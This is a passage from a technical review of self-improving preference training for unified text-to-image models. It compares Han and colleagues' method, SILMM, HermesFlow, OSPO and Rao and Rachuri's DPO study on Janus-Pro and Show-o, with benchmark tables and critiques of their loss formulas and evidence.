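Janus-Pro gains eight points from SFT, mostly in colour and texture, but only 0.23 from DPO, which lowers its colour score. Han and colleagues describe their DPO results as largely consistent with those of SFT. That description fits Show-o, which gains 3.0 points from SFT and 1.8 from DPO, but not Janus-Pro. SFT also lowers Janus-Pro's non-unification score from 26.2% to 17.0%, while DPO lowers it only to 26.0%.

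This reverses what Qu and colleagues found with DreamLLM, where the rejected images supplied nearly all of the useful signal and SFT did almost nothing. It seems that DPO can still improve Janus-Pro. In Oh and colleagues' test, SILMM, which trains with DPO, raised the same model's average for colour, shape and texture by 16.6 points. In Han and colleagues' runs, that average rose by 13.5 points with SFT and by 0.3 with DPO. SILMM uses many more prompts and a different kind of pair, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap between the two DPO results. Rao and Rachuri later found that preference training on Janus-Pro left image quality unchanged too.

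DPO did somewhat better in the first version of the paper, where Han and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for 120 passes over the three-dimensional prompts, which took about 13 hours on four A800 graphics processors. The score in the three-dimensional category rose from 27.4 to 30.5 with DPO and to 32.5 with SFT. The texture score rose by about six points with either method, although texture was not part of the training.

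The SFT gains on Janus-Pro are mostly limited to T2I-CompBench++, whose categories also supplied the training prompts. On GenEval, the overall score moved from 79.4 to 79.9 with SFT and to 79.2 with DPO. With SFT, the counting score rose from 61.5 to 65.0, but the score on prompts that give two objects a colour each fell from 71 to 65. SILMM had also left the larger Janus-Pro's GenEval score roughly unchanged.

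To test how well the model works as its own judge, Han and colleagues repeated the SFT run with images selected by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a judge ten times the model's size. The overall score was 44.78, against 43.29 with self-selected images, so self-selection produced about 84% of the gain from the larger judge. A better judge would therefore have added little to SFT on these prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from selection. Qu and colleagues trained on randomly picked images for SILMM, but Han and colleagues didn't do so in any of their three ablations. Training on even a random set of 2,000 or so of its own images might help Janus-Pro a little.

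Han and colleagues also compare their model with T2I-R1, a version of Janus-Pro-7B that other researchers trained with rewards from outside models. T2I-R1 scores 42.22 on the six categories, slightly below the self-trained SFT model. But T2I-R1 normally expands a prompt into a fuller description before drawing, and Han and colleagues turned that step off so that every model drew from the original prompt.

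### Training on images also changed the judge

Han and colleagues report that the trained models became better at judging images, although none of the training data contained a question about an image. Some change was to be expected because Janus-Pro uses the same language model to answer questions and to generate images, but it is less obvious why the change should be an improvement.

Han and colleagues use a win rate to measure whether training makes the model a better judge. The model judges the same images before and after training, all generated by the untrained model. Only images on which the two verdicts differ count, and the win rate is the share of these on which the trained model's verdict matches that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A win rate of 50% means training has made the judge neither better nor worse.

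The first version of the paper breaks the changed verdicts down by type. The category has 300 test prompts, so the published percentages convert into these numbers of images:

| Effect of the changed verdict | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false acceptance | 13 | 8 |
| Corrects a false refusal | 2 | 2 |
| Adds a false acceptance | 6 | 5 |
| Adds a false refusal | 7 | 4 |
| **Win rate** | **15 of 28 (53.6%)** | **10 of 19 (52.6%)** |

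Most of the improvements are corrected false acceptances, where the model had accepted a picture that did not match the prompt. After training, it rejected these pictures. The revised paper reports the same pattern in more categories, with false acceptances making up 60% to 100% of the corrections at different points in DPO training.

The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Splits of 15 right to 13 wrong, or 10 to 9, are about what chance would produce. After SFT, the model also switched from accepting to refusing 20 times and from refusing to accepting only 8 times. If the model had only become stricter with the old images, it would have corrected some false acceptances and added some false refusals, producing a table much like this one.

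In the revised paper, the average win rate is 58.4% for Janus-Pro after SFT and 55.6% after DPO. These averages count all six categories equally, however few verdicts changed in each. Show-o's 66.7% after SFT comes from four categories at exactly 50% and two at 100%. In one of the two at 100%, the untrained Show-o had rejected only two images out of 300, so one or two changed verdicts may account for the result. Janus-Pro's win rate on positions was 26.7% after SFT. By Qwen's standard, the training had made the model worse at judging positions, while raising its score for drawing them from 16.8 to 23.7.

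Scores changed little on standard tests of image understanding, which have far more questions. SFT raised Janus-Pro's score on MMMU, which has college-level questions, from 32.9 to 35.2, and raised its scores on three other general benchmarks by less than a point. On POPE, which tests whether the model can tell if a given object is in a picture and so comes closest to the self-judge's task, its score fell from 89.0 to 88.5. DPO changed every score by less than a point. These results show that training on images did no serious harm to the model's ability to understand them.

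### The shared-gradient explanation

Han and colleagues explain the link between drawing and judging with a calculation about single training steps. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an image, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change that one step produces. If every prompt is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid y) = \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

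The left side is the change in judging, or how strongly the model connects this image with this prompt. The first term on the right is the change in drawing, and the last is the change in the image's average probability over all prompts.

Suppose there are two prompts, "a metal chair" and "a wooden chair", and the model is equally likely to draw a particular picture of a wooden chair for either. Given the picture, each prompt then has probability 0.5. Training halves the probability of drawing the picture for "a metal chair" and leaves it unchanged for "a wooden chair". The log-probability for "a metal chair" changes by $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, and the log of the average probability over both prompts changes by −0.29. The difference, −0.41, is the change in the log-probability that the picture belongs to "a metal chair". That probability has dropped from 0.5 to one third, so training the model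 not to draw the wrong picture has also made it less likely to accept that picture.

In the example, training affected only one prompt. In a real network, a training step on one prompt also affects others, by an amount that depends on how much their gradients overlap. Han and colleagues argue that the overlap is greatest between similar prompts. When a test prompt closely resembles something in the training data and the alternative prompts don't, the change in drawing is larger than the change in the average, and judging moves in the same direction as drawing.

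As evidence, they looked at the prompts behind the corrected false acceptances. The nearest training prompt was very similar in wording, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, while randomly picked prompts had less similar neighbours. The trained model had also become less likely to reproduce the mismatched image. Wording is only a stand-in for gradients, since comparing the gradients of a model with billions of weights would take a great deal of computation. In the first version, they also looked at prompts whose new image passed Qwen's check where the old one had failed. The model had become less likely to accept the old image for 49 of 77 such prompts after SFT and 30 of 51 after DPO, when about half would be expected by chance.

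The weak point is the use of Bayes' rule, which assumes that the model's judgements follow from the generator's probabilities. Janus-Pro instead reads the picture through a separate encoder before it answers "1" or "0", and nothing forces that answer to agree with the image probabilities. The assumption also fits badly with Han and colleagues' premise that Janus-Pro judges images better than it generates them, because a judge derived only from the generator would have no separate source of information about what is in a picture. The calculation is better read as a reason why judging and generation might change together than as an account of how the model judges.

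If a model's drawing and judging change together, they can also get worse together. Han and colleagues tested this by replacing every training image with the same meaningless one, a single image code repeated across the grid. Both abilities deteriorated in the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, while in the 7-billion version drawing deteriorated and judging held up better. Yet the small model's non-unification score improved, because it rejected fewer of its own images. A developer who watched only that score would have thought the model was improving. In the same version of the paper, Han and colleagues used the lowest non-unification score to decide which saved model to report. They recommend checking the training data with an outside model before training, which would make the method less independent.

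### Returning to the discarded prompts

Han and colleagues keep the prompts that were unusable at the start in a pool, because some may become usable if the model gets better at drawing and judging. After ten passes over the training data, they run the current model on the pooled prompts again and add any prompt that now gives at least one accepted and one refused image to the training set. They call this curriculum learning, because the harder prompts come later.

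For Janus-Pro, the revised paper counts 2,265 usable prompts at the start (its list of training settings gives 1,326). Replay added 1,091 after SFT and 359 after DPO. Show-o had only 226 to begin with and gained about 60 with either method. The effect on the T2I-CompBench++ average was small:

| Model and loss | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B, SFT | 43.29 | 44.18 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, DPO | 35.44 | 35.64 |
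| Show-o, SFT | 52.67 | 52.82 |
| Show-o, DPO | 51.50 | 52.43 |

Replaying the prompts after four passes instead of ten gave Janus-Pro 43.86 with SFT, still slightly above the result without replay.

Some of the prompts were probably recovered by chance rather than through training. If the model accepts 95% of its images for an easy prompt, it will accept all ten candidates about 60% of the time, and the prompt goes into the pool. A fresh set of ten would then include at least one rejected image about 40% of the time, even if training had changed nothing. DPO barely changed Janus-Pro, so a good part of its 359 recovered prompts may have been recovered by chance. The larger number recovered after SFT is better evidence that the model had changed.

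### HermesFlow: training on captions and images together

Han and colleagues compare their version of Show-o with an earlier one that also learned from its own images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained the earlier version on preference pairs for captions and images at the same time. They described it in *HermesFlow* (February 2025), which NeurIPS published later that year.

The training data starts from 5,000 captioned pictures from JourneyDB, a dataset of AI-generated images. For each picture, Show-o writes several captions. BERT, a language model, scores how similar each one is to the original caption. The most similar caption becomes the chosen one and the least similar the rejected one.

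To make the image pair, Show-o generates several images from the original caption, then answers questions about each one. The questions are about the caption and come with correct answers from TIFA, the question-based benchmark that Qu and colleagues also used, and from JourneyDB. The image with the most correct answers becomes the chosen image and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected image, provided that the best image gets more than 60% right.

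In HermesFlow, Show-o judges its own pictures, but much of the scoring relies on external sources. The questions and correct answers come from TIFA and JourneyDB, and BERT ranks the captions. Han and colleagues therefore list HermesFlow among the methods with external rewards. Their own method uses the prompt itself as the question, and the model scores a picture without other help.

Yang and colleagues combine the two pairs in a loss called Pair-DPO:

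$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{caption}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{image}}\big).$$

Each $\Delta$ is an ordinary DPO margin, $\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$, for the caption pair or the image pair, with $\beta = 0.2$. If the two margins are literally multiplied, training could not start, because both are zero at first and each term in the gradient of their product has one of them as a factor. The loss would also fall if the model got both pairs wrong, because the product of two negative margins is positive. For example, if the model prefers the wrong caption and the wrong image, each by a margin of 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the loss is 0.53, lower than the 0.69 at the start.

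The paper's appendix starts its derivation from the sum of two DPO losses, one for captions and one for images. The sum has neither problem, and the same two wrong margins would give a loss of 2.07. Going from the sum to the product is invalid because $\log\sigma(a) + \log\sigma(b)$ does not equal $\log\sigma(ab)$. Since training evidently changed the model, the experiments probably used the sum.

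Yang and colleagues ran three rounds. In each new round, Show-o draws fresh images, and the best of them becomes the chosen image. If it scores higher than the previous round's chosen image, that older image becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the rejected image stays the same. As the model improves, the chosen and rejected images therefore become closer in quality. The same rule applies to captions.

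| Training of Show-o | GenEval | DPG-Bench | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 67.48 | 80.0 | 27.4 |
| DPO on caption pairs | 0.58 | 67.88 | 80.8 | 27.8 |
| DPO on image pairs | 0.70 | 70.03 | 80.5 | 27.5 |
| Pair-DPO, one round | 0.68 | 70.19 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| Pair-DPO, three rounds | 0.69 | 70.22 | 81.4 | 28.3 |

Ordinary DPO on the image pairs accounts for nearly all of the improvement in image generation, and it scores slightly higher than Pair-DPO on GenEval. The captions mainly improve understanding, by about a point. As with SILMM, almost all of the gain comes in the first round. Yang and colleagues also found that Show-o ended up worse than it started when they sampled too few candidates for each prompt, and that images needed more candidates than captions did. With few candidates, the best and the worst may hardly differ, which makes the labels noisy.

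Yang and colleagues base HermesFlow on the same premise as Han and colleagues' method, and they try to test it directly. They ask a model questions about existing pictures and use its accuracy as the understanding score. Then they have the model generate pictures from the captions of the existing ones, ask GPT-4o the same questions about the new pictures, and use GPT-4o's accuracy as the generation score. Show-o scores 0.520 for understanding and 0.433 for generation, and VILA-U scores 0.646 and 0.477. After Pair-DPO, Show-o scores 0.533 and 0.497, which cuts the gap from 0.087 to 0.036.

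The size of such a gap depends on the grader used for each score. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to be strict with blurred or incomplete objects, and a more lenient grader would have found a smaller gap. The two scores also come from different images. A model could answer questions well about JourneyDB's polished images and still misjudge its own flawed ones, and selecting pairs requires only that it judge its own images well.

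In Han and colleagues' tests, HermesFlow does no better than Show-o. Show-o without the preference training scores 70.1 on GenEval and HermesFlow scores 68.0, while on T2I-CompBench++ they score 49.66 and 49.65. Yang and colleagues report a rise on GenEval from 0.53 to 0.69, but they took the starting value from the original Show-o paper. Show-o has more than one version, and the two groups' baselines differ so much that they probably come from different versions. If HermesFlow started from the stronger version, most of its reported gain on GenEval was present before the preference training.

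## OSPO: replacing best-of-N pairing with deliberately altered prompts

SILMM and the method of Han and colleagues both rely on chance to produce a worse picture for each pair. OSPO (object-centric self-improving preference optimisation) produces one deliberately, by having the model rewrite the prompt to describe something slightly different and then draw that. Oh and colleagues at Korea University released the method in mid-2025 and presented a heavily revised version at CVPR in 2026.

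### Pairs in which neither image is better

The idea came from examining the pairs that best-of-N pairing produces. In the first version of *Object-centric Self-improving Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Janus-Pro-7B generate ten images for each of 2,000 prompts. An outside model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, split each prompt into yes-or-no questions and answered them for every image. For a considerable share of the prompts, the best and worst images got the same answer to every question. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the images more random, did not solve the problem.

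For the revised paper, Oh and colleagues examined 16,000 pairs that Janus-Pro-7B had built using SILMM's method, and again found many with no such difference. They call a pair preference-ambiguous if both images get exactly the same details right. A preference-ambiguous pair is also preference-false if both images get every detail right or both get every detail wrong. A detail counts as right when the judge gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The table shows some possible pairs for the prompt "a blue house and a purple cat".

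| Chosen image | Rejected image | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Red house, purple cat | Green house, purple cat | Preference-ambiguous |
| Blue house, purple cat | Blue house, purple cat | Preference-ambiguous and preference-false |
| Red house, grey cat | White house, black cat | Preference-ambiguous and preference-false |
| Blue house, purple cat | Blue house, grey cat | Neither |

The model can learn something definite about the prompt only from the last pair. Training on the pair in the second row would make a correct image less likely. Very easy prompts tend to produce pairs like the second, and very hard prompts tend to produce pairs like the third.

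The definitions probably exclude too many pairs, though. The pancake pair from the SILMM example would count as preference-false, because the definitions don't account for how confident the judge is in each answer. Most of DreamLLM's attribute gain depended on that confidence, so some pairs that OSPO treats as noise must carry information.

### Altering the prompt

OSPO starts with prompts that the model writes itself, in the same four categories as SILMM's and from nearly the same templates. The revised version uses 25,000 of them. The model then alters each prompt in one of three ways, following worked examples that people wrote. Oh and colleagues give these results:

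| Original prompt | Replace | Swap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| a blue house and a purple cat | a green house and a yellow cat | a purple house and a blue cat | a blue house |
| a book above a dog | a book under a dog | a dog above a book | a dog and a book |

Swapping keeps the same words and changes only which object they describe, so it targets a mistake that image generators often make. Dropping gives a weaker contrast, because a picture of "a dog and a book" may well show the book above the dog and so match the original prompt too. For a prompt with a single object, such as "a green dress", the model uses only replacement, three times with different random seeds. For prompts about actions, it uses replacement and dropping.

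The model doesn't always follow the instruction. In one published example, the original prompt describes multicoloured beads below a glass vase. The "drop" version removes the vase, but it also changes the beads to plain red and yellow ones that are floating.

Next, the model expands the original and altered prompts into longer descriptions of the same scene. For the house and the cat, both descriptions include a porch, wooden steps and wildflowers in a spring breeze, and differ only in which of the two is blue and which is purple. Oh and colleagues added this step because short prompts leave too much of the image unspecified. Images generated from "a blue house and a purple cat" and "a purple house and a blue cat" might also differ in viewpoint, style and background, and training on a preference between them would then reward all of those differences together.

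Janus-Pro generates the chosen image from the expanded original prompt and the rejected image from the expanded altered prompt. It does this for three alterations, so each original prompt yields three candidate pairs, or six images, compared with ten for SILMM on SEED-LLaMA.

The rejected image is usually a competent picture of the wrong thing. That makes the label more reliable, but the model isn't training on its own typical failures. If Janus-Pro tends to paint the cat the colour of the house, best-of-N pairing will eventually use such a picture as the rejected image, whereas OSPO will do so only if an altered prompt happens to describe that mistake.

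### What is left for the self-judge

OSPO uses the self-judge only to choose which pairs to train on, because the prompts already determine which image in each pair is preferred. In SILMM, the judge's scores determine that. OSPO's judge scores images with the same formula, and Oh and colleagues keep a pair only if its chosen image scores above 0.6. In the pancake example, the image that scored 0.73 would pass and the one that scored 0.41 would not. This filter removes many prompts that the model can't draw properly even with a detailed description. Raising the threshold improved the results slightly but left fewer pairs to train on.

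The judge's scores also determine which of the three pairs goes into training. In the first version, Oh and colleagues wanted the two images to differ in one detail and otherwise be alike. They computed a local score from the separate questions and a global score from a single question about the whole prompt. For each pair they took the gap between the chosen and the rejected image on both scores, and then computed

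$$T_i = \frac{\delta^i_{\text{local}}/\Delta_{\text{local}}}{\delta^i_{\text{global}}/\Delta_{\text{global}}},$$

where $\delta^i$ is the gap for pair $i$ and $\Delta$ is the largest such gap among the three pairs. The pair with the highest $T$ wins. With invented numbers:

| Alteration | Local gap | Global gap | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Swap | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
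| Drop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The swapped pair wins because its local gap is almost the largest while its global gap is the smallest. But the ratio is unreliable when gaps are negative. Suppose the "drop" pair had gaps of −0.20 and −0.05, so the judge scored the rejected image slightly higher on both measures. The two minus signs cancel, $T$ comes to 2.67, and the pair goes into training even though the judge's scores imply that it is mislabelled.

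### Giving objects more weight in the loss

OSPO trains with SimPO. The ordinary SimPO loss gives all 576 image tokens the same weight, although most of them may show grass or sky. The revised version therefore gives a higher weight to the tokens that depict the objects in the prompt. In the notation used earlier, with $w_t$ for the weight of an image's $t$-th token and $y_{w,t}$ and $y_{l,t}$ for the tokens of the chosen and the rejected image, the loss is

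$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(y_{l,t}) - \gamma\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Each image has its own set of weights, and every token probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For Janus-Pro, Oh and colleagues set $\beta = 5$, $\gamma = 2.5$ and $\lambda = 2$. Ignoring the weights, the chosen image's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected image's by 0.5 to meet the target, a difference of 288 in total log-probability over the whole image. This target is demanding for a loss without a reference model. The SFT term on the chosen image helps stabilise training, as in Han and colleagues' DPO runs.

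OSPO computes the weights from the model's attention, which determines how strongly one token draws on another. The language-processing library spaCy picks out the noun phrases in the prompt. For each phrase, OSPO averages the attention between its words and every image token, across all attention heads and all but the earliest and latest layers. The resulting map is brightest where the model was drawing that object. Otsu's method, a standard thresholding technique, splits the map into object and background, and a blur softens the edges. Background tokens get a weight of 1 and tokens at the centre of an object get $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how strong the emphasis is.

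The supplement to the revised paper defines these maps by the attention from the words to the image tokens. But Janus-Pro works strictly from left to right, so a word cannot attend to image tokens that come after it. The working code presumably uses the attention in the opposite direction, from the image tokens back to the words.

To check the masks, Oh and colleagues compared them with those of Grounded-SAM-2, a specialised segmentation system, on 500 training examples per category. The area both masks cover divided by the area either covers averaged 0.55 for chosen images and 0.53 for rejected ones, so the masks find the objects, but only roughly. Training with the specialised masks raised the attribute score from 75.6 to 76.9 and left GenEval at 0.83. Rough masks may be good enough, or the weighting may not matter much, and comparing two kinds of mask can't separate these explanations.

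### Results on Janus-Pro

The two versions of the paper report rather different numbers for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. T2I-CompBench++ scores are again on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Start | SILMM, first version | OSPO, first version | SILMM, revised | OSPO, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 52.2 | 83.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 85.7 |
| Colour, shape and texture (mean) | 41.8 | 71.7 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 75.6 |
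| Complex scenes | 38.7 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 41.5 |
| GenEval | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

OSPO scores higher than SILMM on every row in both versions, but the size of its lead is much less certain. On colour, shape and texture, the lead grew from 7 points to 17 between the versions because SILMM's score fell by 13 points while OSPO's fell by less. A change that large in the same method on the same model shows how much these comparisons depend on training settings, so the smaller lead is the safer estimate.

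OSPO clearly improves on the starting model. It also improved layout substantially, from 29.2 to 44.7 in the revised version, which SILMM had mostly failed to do on its original three models. Relations hardly changed, from 31.1 to 31.6, as expected for a category measured with CLIPScore.

As with SILMM, the largest gains are on the benchmark whose prompts most resemble the training prompts. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and use GenEval and DPG-Bench to test generalisation. The improvements on these two are small. The GenEval score rose by three points, and the DPG-Bench score was 85.6, compared with 83.8 for the untrained model as reported in the first version. On MSCOCO-30K, a set of ordinary photo captions, image-caption similarity rose from 0.235 to 0.239, so training on odd combinations like purple cats did not harm performance on everyday prompts.

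Oh and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the images that Janus-Pro, SILMM and OSPO generated for 27 prompts. OSPO had the highest average ratings for showing the right objects, for giving them the right attributes, and for image quality. The study is small, but it doesn't share the weaknesses of the automatic scorers.

### Counting got worse before it got better

In the first version, OSPO raised GenEval's position score from 0.79 to 0.85 and the score for two objects with a colour each from 0.66 to 0.75, but the counting score fell from 0.59 to 0.40. If counting had stayed the same, the overall score would have been about 0.84 instead of 0.80. SILMM's counting score fell further, to 0.35. On T2I-CompBench++, however, Oh and colleagues measured better counting after training with either method, and with OSPO the score rose from 44.3 to 52.6.

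Altered prompts are least reliable for counting. If the original prompt asks for three cups and the altered one for four, a generator that often miscounts may draw four cups for the first and three for the second, which reverses the labels. The self-judge is supposed to discard such pairs, but Han and colleagues' results suggest that Janus-Pro accepts most pictures with the wrong number of objects. This can't fully explain OSPO's counting results, because SILMM doesn't alter prompts and did worse.

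Training strength also seems to matter. Oh and colleagues report that a larger $\beta$ raises attribute scores but risks making counting worse. The first version used $\beta = 10$, no SFT term, and a learning rate four times the revised version's. With the revised settings, attribute scores fell by about three points and the GenEval score rose by three. This looks like a reasonable trade, since GenEval's prompts are further from the training data.

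### Which parts of the method matter

In the first version, Oh and colleagues removed one part of OSPO at a time. They also ran best-of-N pairing with and without the self-judge, applying their own scoring rule to SILMM's candidates. The table shows both experiments, with GenEval on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training of Janus-Pro-7B | Attributes | Layout | Complex | DPG-Bench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
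| None | 41.8 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 83.8 | 80 |
| Best-of-N candidates, random pairs | 40.5 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 83.9 | 79.3 |
| Best-of-N candidates, judge picks the pair | 63.9 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| OSPO | 79.1 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 85.9 | 79.8 |
| OSPO, random choice among the three pairs | 78.6 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 85.5 | 78.8 |
| OSPO without altered prompts | 71.0 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| OSPO without expanded prompts | 70.4 | 27.7 | 39.4 | 85.7 | 80.0 |

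The gains from best-of-N pairing depend entirely on the judge. Random pairs barely changed the scores for attributes and layout and made complex scenes worse, while the judge's pairs added 22 points on attributes and almost nine on layout. Selection clearly improved layout on Janus-Pro, whereas its effect on layout had been unclear for DreamLLM.

Choosing randomly among OSPO's three pairs lowered scores by only half a point on attributes and about one point on layout. This is probably because every OSPO pair keeps the label that its prompts gave it, whereas a random pair in best-of-N has a random label, so the comparison isn't quite symmetrical. Most of OSPO's supervision comes from the model's ability to edit sentences and follow a detailed description. The model still makes and labels its own training images, but its judgement of those images contributes little. Consistent with this, Oh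 and colleagues got nearly the same results when a stronger outside model did the filtering.

The altered prompts account for less of the improvement than the method's description suggests. When both images come from the expanded original prompt instead, the attribute score drops by eight points, but layout rises by almost three and GenEval by half a point. Oh and colleagues describe the effect of altered prompts as smaller in categories with little contrast, although their table shows a negative effect for layout.

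Expanding the prompts matters more for layout. Without that step, the score fell to 27.7, slightly below the untrained model's, even though the altered prompts were still in use. This is probably partly because short prompts give a poor chosen image. Oh and colleagues later had InternVL3.5-14B, another outside model, score images drawn from original and expanded prompts. Chosen images from the expanded prompts matched better in every category. Some of OSPO's gain may therefore come from teaching the model to draw from a short prompt what it could already draw from a long one, which doesn't require a rejected image.

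The choice of loss is less critical. DPO in place of SimPO also produced large gains, though smaller ones on most tests.

### Cost, further rounds and another model

One round of the revised method takes 20.2 hours on eight A100 graphics processors:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 0.07 |
| Altering and expanding prompts | 5.06 |
| Drawing images and extracting masks | 6.80 |
| Judging and picking pairs | 6.45 |
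| Training | 1.83 |

Training takes less than a tenth of the total time. Generating and judging three pairs per prompt takes about 13 hours. The first version's ablation suggests that much of this is avoidable, because one pair per prompt, picked without the judge, would have done almost as well. But that test predates the 0.6 threshold, and without the judge nobody would know which chosen images had failed.

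Oh and colleagues ran three rounds, each starting from the model that the previous one had produced.

| Round | Attributes | Layout | Complex | DPG-Bench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.8 | 29.2 | 38.7 | – | 0.80 |
| 1 | 75.6 | 44.7 | 41.5 | 85.61 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 45.5 | 41.2 | 86.00 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 45.5 | 41.8 | 85.84 | 0.835 |

OSPO's gains levelled off after the first round. The second and third rounds together added 0.4 points on attributes and half a point on GenEval for another 40 hours of computation, although the OSPO paper describes the improvement as steady and continuing through the later rounds. SILMM and HermesFlow also levelled off after one round, so better pairs don't seem to remove the limit. The weights the group released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the account KU-AGI, are from the first round.

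OSPO helped much less on UniTok-MLLM-8B, another unified model, which rose from 64.6 to 67.7 on attributes and from 0.59 to 0.62 on GenEval, while its layout score stayed at 41.4. UniTok started higher than Janus-Pro on attributes but considerably lower on GenEval, where it had more room to improve. Oh and colleagues note that UniTok is weaker at understanding images and at reasoning, and OSPO needs both. The same model has to alter a prompt sensibly, expand it without losing the difference, draw both versions and recognise when the chosen image has failed. An error at any of these steps ends up in the training pair.

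## Rao and Rachuri: preference training that left image quality unchanged

SILMM and OSPO both improved Janus-Pro's prompt match with preference pairs, while DPO barely improved it in Han and colleagues' runs. In March 2026, Rao and Rachuri reported training both sizes of Janus-Pro with DPO in seven ways, none of which improved its images. They conclude that DPO on a fixed set of pairs cannot improve image generation in this model family, and they suspect that the discrete image tokens are the cause. If that is right, self-selected pairs would not help such a model, however well it judges its own images.

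### Training and results

Rao and Rachuri originally set out to test whether DPO can improve image generation and question answering at the same time. For question answering, they built 1,300 pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Janus-Pro answered each question twice, and the answer that covered more of the human captions' content became the chosen one. For generation, they built 288 pairs, each with a real photograph as the chosen image and Janus-Pro's picture for the same caption as the rejected one. They kept a pair only if CLIP rated the photograph as closer to the caption.

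Two of the seven strategies train on only one kind of pair, and five combine both kinds with different weights or corrections. Rao and Rachuri also tried two ways of combining separately trained models. They ran every strategy with three random seeds, generated 200 images per seed with each trained model, and measured CLIPScore with a larger version of CLIP than the one used to filter the pairs. The table gives the main results, with answers on a scale of 0 to 6.

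| Training | 7B, CLIPScore | 7B, answers | 1B, CLIPScore | 1B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.87 | 2.49 | 25.10 | 2.57 |
| Question-answering pairs only | 26.82 | 2.75 | 24.85 | 2.95 |
| Image pairs only | 26.74 | 2.50 | 24.13 | 2.56 |
| Both, equal weights | 26.93 | 2.49 | 24.64 | 2.71 |
| Both, weights balanced by gradient size | 27.02 | 2.50 | 24.39 | 2.75 |

The larger model's best result was a rise of 0.15, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The smaller model's CLIPScore fell under every strategy.

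CLIPScore can miss small improvements. Scores vary so much from image to image that the difference between two of the 7B models has a standard error of about 0.3, so only a change of roughly 0.6 would be distinguishable from noise. OSPO raised image-caption similarity on ordinary photo captions by 0.4 on this scale, and a test of this size would probably have missed that too. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the lack of improvement, because the training loss hardly changed either.

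### An external judge picked the pairs

Pairing photographs with generated images mostly teaches a model to imitate photographs, so Rao and Rachuri built a second set of pairs in which Janus-Pro drew both images. For each of 200 captions, it drew one image at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and one at 1.2. Rao and Rachuri scored both images with CLIP, used the higher-scoring one as the chosen image, and discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.5. Training on the remaining 153 pairs gave a CLIPScore of 26.71, again slightly below the model's score before preference training.

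The study therefore does not test self-selection. CLIP judged Janus-Pro's pictures for training, and CLIP is weak on the details covered by the questions in SILMM and OSPO. With only two candidates per caption, rather than the ten that Han and colleagues sampled, the chosen image was also less likely to be clearly better than the rejected one. The result still matters for self-selection, because a self-judge would be useless if models could not learn from image pairs through DPO at all.

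One side result concerns self-judging. Janus-Pro answered "no" to virtually all of Rao and Rachuri's yes-or-no questions about whether objects were present in a picture, even before training. Han and colleagues measured 89% accuracy for the same model on POPE, the benchmark this test imitates. The two groups' prompts or answer parsing must have differed, so a model's judgements of its own images may depend heavily on how a developer asks the question.

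### What a loss of ln 2 means

Training on image pairs alone barely changed the image generator. The DPO loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.693, and ended at 0.691 with image pairs alone, compared with 0.219 with question-answering pairs alone. If all image pairs had the same margin, a final loss of 0.691 at $\beta = 0.1$ would mean that the chosen image had become only about 4% more likely relative to the rejected one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model was 0.041 per image, compared with 3.84 per answer after training on question answering.

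Rao and Rachuri infer from the flat loss that the model gives chosen and rejected images nearly equal log-probabilities, but the loss doesn't show this. DPO measures each image against the reference model, so the loss would start at 0.693 even for two images whose log-probabilities differed by hundreds, and it would stay there until training separated the chosen images from the rejected ones. The images may be indistinguishable to the model, but a low learning rate, too few steps, or pairs that push the weights in unrelated directions would also keep the loss flat.

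### Large gradients that rarely agree

Before training, Rao and Rachuri computed gradients for 200 image pairs and 200 question-answering pairs. A gradient gives the change in each weight that would lower the loss fastest. In the 7B model, the average cosine between an image gradient and a question-answering gradient was −0.0001, so the two were nearly orthogonal and a small step for one task should hardly affect the other. The image gradients were about 14 times as large as the question-answering gradients in the 7B model and 11 times as large in the 1B model. They attribute this mainly to length, because an image has 576 tokens and an answer has 30 to 100.

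Gradients of that size are hard to reconcile with their claim that each image pair provides "negligible gradient signal". The gradients from different image pairs do, however, have little direction in common. The average cosine between the gradients of consecutive image pairs was 0.006, compared with 0.040 for question answering. This means that the direction the pairs share accounts for less than 1% of a single gradient's squared length. In an average over 128 pairs, the unrelated parts would largely cancel, and the shared direction would account for over 40% of the average's squared length.

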